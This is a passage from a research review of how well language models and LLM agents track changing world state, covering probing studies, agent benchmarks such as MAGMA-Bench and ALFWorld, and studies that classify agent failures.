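*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that models keep no running record. It used the bAbI stories about people who carry objects between rooms. A simulator recorded where every person and object was after each sentence, and a decoder predicted all these locations from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence. On 1,200 test stories, the decoder located the objects correctly 98.1% of the time and got every location right in 82.8% of the stories.

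The decoder does much more than a linear probe. It first estimates where each person is and who holds each object, using its own estimate from the previous sentence. A fixed rule then places each object with whoever holds it, or leaves it where it was. The table shows how much difference these additions make.

| What the decoder does | Input | Objects located correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each location directly with a linear probe | activations | 42.0 |
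| Estimates people and holders sentence by sentence, then applies the rule | activations | 46.2 |
| Also learns when each sentence changes a state | activations | 98.1 |
| Also learns when each sentence changes a state | the current sentence's word embeddings | 98.5 |

The decoder in the last row gets 98.5% from embeddings, which represent single words before any layer has processed them and so contain nothing about earlier sentences. The decoder must therefore be doing the tracking itself. Liu says the high scores don't show that the language model maintains the state. The results also hardly varied with the model, from 98.0% for one with half a billion parameters to 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect if the decoder does most of the tracking.

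The rows without this memory are closer to what Tang and colleagues measured. These rows, at 42% and 46%, suggest that the activations at the end of a sentence hold only part of the current state in an easily readable form. The stories and models differ, so the agreement is rough.

### Earlier probing results

Several earlier probes did find a running state. Tang and colleagues cite work in which other researchers could read the current board from a model trained only on Othello moves. Beckmann and colleagues could read a taxi's position from a model trained only on routes. Each of these models was trained on one small world, where nearly every prediction depends on the current state. A model trained on general text gains little from working out the contents of seven boxes when the next sentence may concern only one of them or none. In a related study that Tang and colleagues mention, language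 models doing mental arithmetic also deferred the calculation until the last token.

In Kim and Schuster's reanalysis of the beakers, the probe succeeded almost only on easy cases, which is a reason for caution about the positive results. A probing score needs to be compared with what the probe could achieve without the model. Liu made this comparison, and it changed the conclusion.

### What carries over to reasoning models

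None of these studies tested a reasoning model. The theoretical limit applies to each token such a model writes, not to the whole answer, so it doesn't prevent the model from tracking state if the model writes enough tokens. The model doesn't need to record the state after every step. If its layers can combine eight swaps, it can write down the order of the cups after every eighth swap.

The findings about boxes may partly apply to reasoning models, since developers usually make these by training an ordinary model further, and the "removed" tag could still be there. How much the tag matters would depend on what the model writes. If the model lists the contents of every box after each operation, it can answer from the latest list, and the tag has to work over only one sentence. If it only repeats the operations, the final answer still depends on collecting them correctly. Tang and colleagues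 suggest, but haven't tested, that a chain of thought helps because it shortens the distance over which such signals have to last. In CodeLlama, the tag at the box number faded steadily as the story went on, but the tag at the object, which causes the errors, did not.

Size alone removed one of the three failures in Llama 3.1 70B and roughly halved the other two, so current models may no longer show them, even without reasoning. Running the 900 stories on a recent model, once with reasoning on and once with it off, would take little compute and would separate the effect of size from the effect of writing out reasoning.

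## State errors in agents at work

An agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next one, sometimes hundreds of times. No one asks it about the state directly, so a state error shows up only in what it does. Some researchers look for these errors by changing what the agent knows about the state and measuring whether it does better. Others read failed runs and sort the mistakes by type.

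### Robots with unfinished jobs

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in charge of one to three simulated robots that sort laundry, make coffee or deliver things. The model calls ready-made skills such as "take" and "put". New instructions arrive during the work, for example to stop one job, do another and come back to the first later. The model can see which robots are busy and what each skill reported, but it gets no list of finished and pending jobs. The benchmark has 99 tasks that need between 10 and 90 skills. Each comes in several versions, some with failing skills or changed instructions, making 1,254 episodes in total.

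The main experiment on state used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and varied what the model knew about the past.

| What the model that chooses the actions receives | Result |
|---|---|
| The full history | low success, even on tasks of 10 to 15 skills |
| A paragraph that a second copy of the model writes at every step | worse than the full history |
| A structured record that a second copy updates | worse than the full history |
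| The true lists of finished and remaining goals | better than the full history |

Bernat and colleagues plot these results without printing the scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. In a related test on episodes without disturbances, gpt-oss-20b completed 5.7% of episodes with the full history, 3.0% with only the last 32 messages and 1.0% with the last eight.

The true lists repair the model's memory, but they also turn the user's requests into separate goals, so part of the gain may come from the model not having to interpret the instructions. A model that fails about 94% of the time also has other problems, and the researchers did not give the true lists to any stronger model.

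They also trained Qwen3 4B on 261,646 example decisions. The table shows percentages over all versions of the tasks.

| Skills needed | 10–15 | 16–30 | 31–45 | 46–65 | 66–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Success after training | 73 | 39 | 32 | 30 | 22 |
| Goals completed after training | 80 | 67 | 53 | 53 | 37 |

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning how to call the skills. The decline with length resembles the one on long written procedures, but the longer tasks also come from a different mix of scenarios.

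The results for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, are more informative about current agents. Without disturbances, it completed 25 of 34 tasks with one robot and 26 of 35 with several. Only 0.09% of its skill calls assigned a robot wrongly given the current situation. But when a user interrupted a job that the model later had to resume, it completed the job in only 12 of 21 cases. A plausible explanation is that the model can see at every step whether a robot is busy, while a suspended job appears only in the history. Still, 21 cases are few, and a resumed job can fail for reasons other than forgetting. The trained Qwen3 4B completed none of its 12 interrupted jobs.

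### When an accurate list is not enough

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes a similar experiment with office projects. Each project has 15 steps, such as requesting quotes and choosing a vendor, and some steps must wait for others. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and occasionally asks for a finished step again. The agent must carry out each permitted step exactly once and refuse the rest. The table shows strict success for Qwen3 235B without reasoning, over 128 projects per row.

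| What the agent gets in addition to the conversation | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 |
| An accurate checklist of every step | 55 |
| An instruction for each request, such as "blocked" or "already done" | 84 |
| The same instruction, plus a program that refuses forbidden actions | 98 |

In one project, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and ordered a second certificate. An agent can therefore take a wrong action even when it has the state right.

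The 98% score is weak evidence about the model, because a responder that carried out every request would score at least 99% behind the same program. Reasoning before each reply also narrowed the differences between the rows.

A ledger that the agent kept itself worked better than the accurate checklist, but in MAGMA-Bench, a state written by a model did worse than the plain history. The results probably differ because the ledger was added to the conversation, while the summaries in MAGMA-Bench replaced the history, so any goal missing from a summary was lost. Qwen3 235B is also a much larger model than gpt-oss-20b.

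### Success without tracking, and the reverse

An agent can also succeed without following the state closely. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. After each move, the agent reads a sentence about the result and a list of the actions now possible. When the researchers replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens", all agents but one nearly always chose the same next action that they had chosen after the original report.

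One of these agents, GiGPO-7B, solved 91.8% of new games, and 87.3% when some of its actions silently failed. It detected a failure only when the next action it needed wasn't possible, which added 7.4 steps per game. It still solved 74.6% with every result sentence blanked out. The list of possible actions reveals much of the state, and producing such a list was one of the hardest tasks on ACPBench Hard.

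Agents can also identify a problem and still respond to it badly. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier came and went. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84–88% of the problems, typically within a week. Yet two of the four ended with higher costs than a simple reordering rule that ignores warning signs. Some models ordered too little, too late, and others paid more for protection than it was worth.

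Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' weakness is in getting from a correct diagnosis to the right action. Their reference policy, which sets the top of the scale, uses the exact probabilities that govern the hidden problems. The models get only a description in words, so part of the gap between them and the policy may come from missing information. The comparison with the simple rule doesn't have this problem.

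### How often studies blame state tracking

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures on 467 planning problems, such as staff rosters, delivery routes and factory schedules. The models write the whole plan in one response, so they aren't acting as agents, but the problems resemble office work more than Blocksworld does. A plan fails if it misses any item on a checklist, and each failure gets one main label. The label "state tracking" means the model failed to preserve or update the solution as it developed.

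| | Plans that failed (%) | Failures due to calculation or assignment (%) | Failures due to state tracking (%) | State-tracking failures among all plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 36.8 | 65.5 | 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus, thinking | 66.0 | 70.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.7 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

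Across the 11 models in this analysis, state tracking accounts for 5.3% to 11.3% of failures, and wrong calculations or assignments for 60.9% to 83.5%. The best model, GPT-5.4, has the highest share of state-tracking failures, mainly because it makes fewer errors of other kinds. The last column multiplies each model's failure rate by this share to estimate how often it fails at state tracking, and GPT-5.4 is near the lower end. The estimates in that column are upper limits because Zhao and colleagues left blank answers out of the shares.

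*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents that fix software, work in a computer terminal or analyse biological data. People marked the incorrect steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then put each error into one of 88 predefined categories. The counts below cover 6,967 errors from the software and terminal runs. An error is fresh if it doesn't result from an earlier one.

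| Family of mistakes | Share of all mistakes (%) | Fresh errors within the family (%) | Categories in which a state error could end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1 | 35 | action not valid in the current context; actions out of order |
| Planning | 24.0 | 46 | skipped step |
| Reasoning | 10.8 | 69 | false assumption about the state; action impossible in the current state |
| Tools and environment | 6.9 | 75 | state assumed without checking |
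| Perception | 1.5 | 51 | imagined state; missed state change |
| Memory | 1.2 | 74 | lost track of progress; confused entities |
| Four other families | 10.5 | 19 to 68 | – |

The category "missed state change" covers agents that overlook a change or wrongly believe that something succeeded. Gemini never used this category. Memory errors account for only 86 of the 6,967 mistakes (1.2%) and about 2% of new errors.

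### Why these counts are uncertain

Agents may still miss state changes even though the figure for "missed state change" is zero. The judge had to choose one category for each mistake, and an agent that believes in a success that never happened also fits "imagined state", which Rahman and colleagues define as believing something the output doesn't support. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, classified the same mistakes and agreed with the judge fairly well on the family (Cohen's kappa of 0.66) but poorly on the exact category (0.30). Rahman and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from single categories.

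Sorting mistakes into families can also hide state errors. If an agent forgets that it has moved a file and tries to open it at the old location, the log shows an invalid command, which counts as an action error, the largest family. Rahman and colleagues found that action errors make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, so many of them result from something earlier. Their definition of a mistake also excludes steps in which the agent only reads something, so misreading a file can count only once it affects a decision. Some of the software agents ran in OpenHands, which doesn't record their reasoning, so a judge can't see the false belief behind a wrong command in those runs.

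The example failure published in PlanningBench is hard to label as a single type of error. A workshop has to finish six orders in six shifts over three days, and raw material arrives each morning. The model's plan leaves the last order one batch short. On the second night there was a free slot and exactly 9 kg of material left, enough for one batch of the fifth order. Running that batch then would have freed the slot needed on the third day. The failure could be described as losing track of the remaining slot and material, choosing a bad assignment or failing to look ahead.

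Zhao and colleagues' explanation of this failure also contains a state error. They write that the plan uses 177 kg on the third day when only 174 kg is available, but 174 kg is only that morning's delivery. The 9 kg left over from the second day brings the stock to 183 kg. Nothing in the task forbids using the leftover stock, so the plan fails for a reason other than the claimed shortage.

Error counts also depend on the counting rule. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human-labeled steps from 1,000 runs of agents that use tools such as web search. After an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. If an agent misreads the state at step 3 of 10 and every later step builds on that mistake, this rule gives eight errors, while counting only first mistakes gives one. The weakest agent had a fairly high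 share of correct steps because it gave up early. The human annotators agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps, but the three models that supplied reference labels agreed with the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1%, which is another reason to be careful with categories that a model assigned.

Annotators found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

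### What this means for the question sets

None of these studies tested the same models on both a state-tracking question set and a long agent task, so they don't show whether a model's score on one predicts its score on the other. The closest result is StepBench's correlation between scores on reordering and on full plans, but no agent carried out those written plans.

In the experiments, agents fail in some of the ways the question sets test for. They lose track of suspended jobs and repeat finished steps, and at least one small model acts better when given the true state. These failures are easiest to see where the environment doesn't display the state. A question set is closer to that situation than to ALFWorld, because the model has to work out the state from the text alone.

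How much a mistake matters also depends on the feedback an agent receives, which question sets do not provide. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, although their reasoning had overlooked the error in 76% of cases. Failing tests and error messages often revealed the errors they had missed. The terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues call the comparison between these domains preliminary, but it suggests that two agents with the same ability to track state could have very different success rates.
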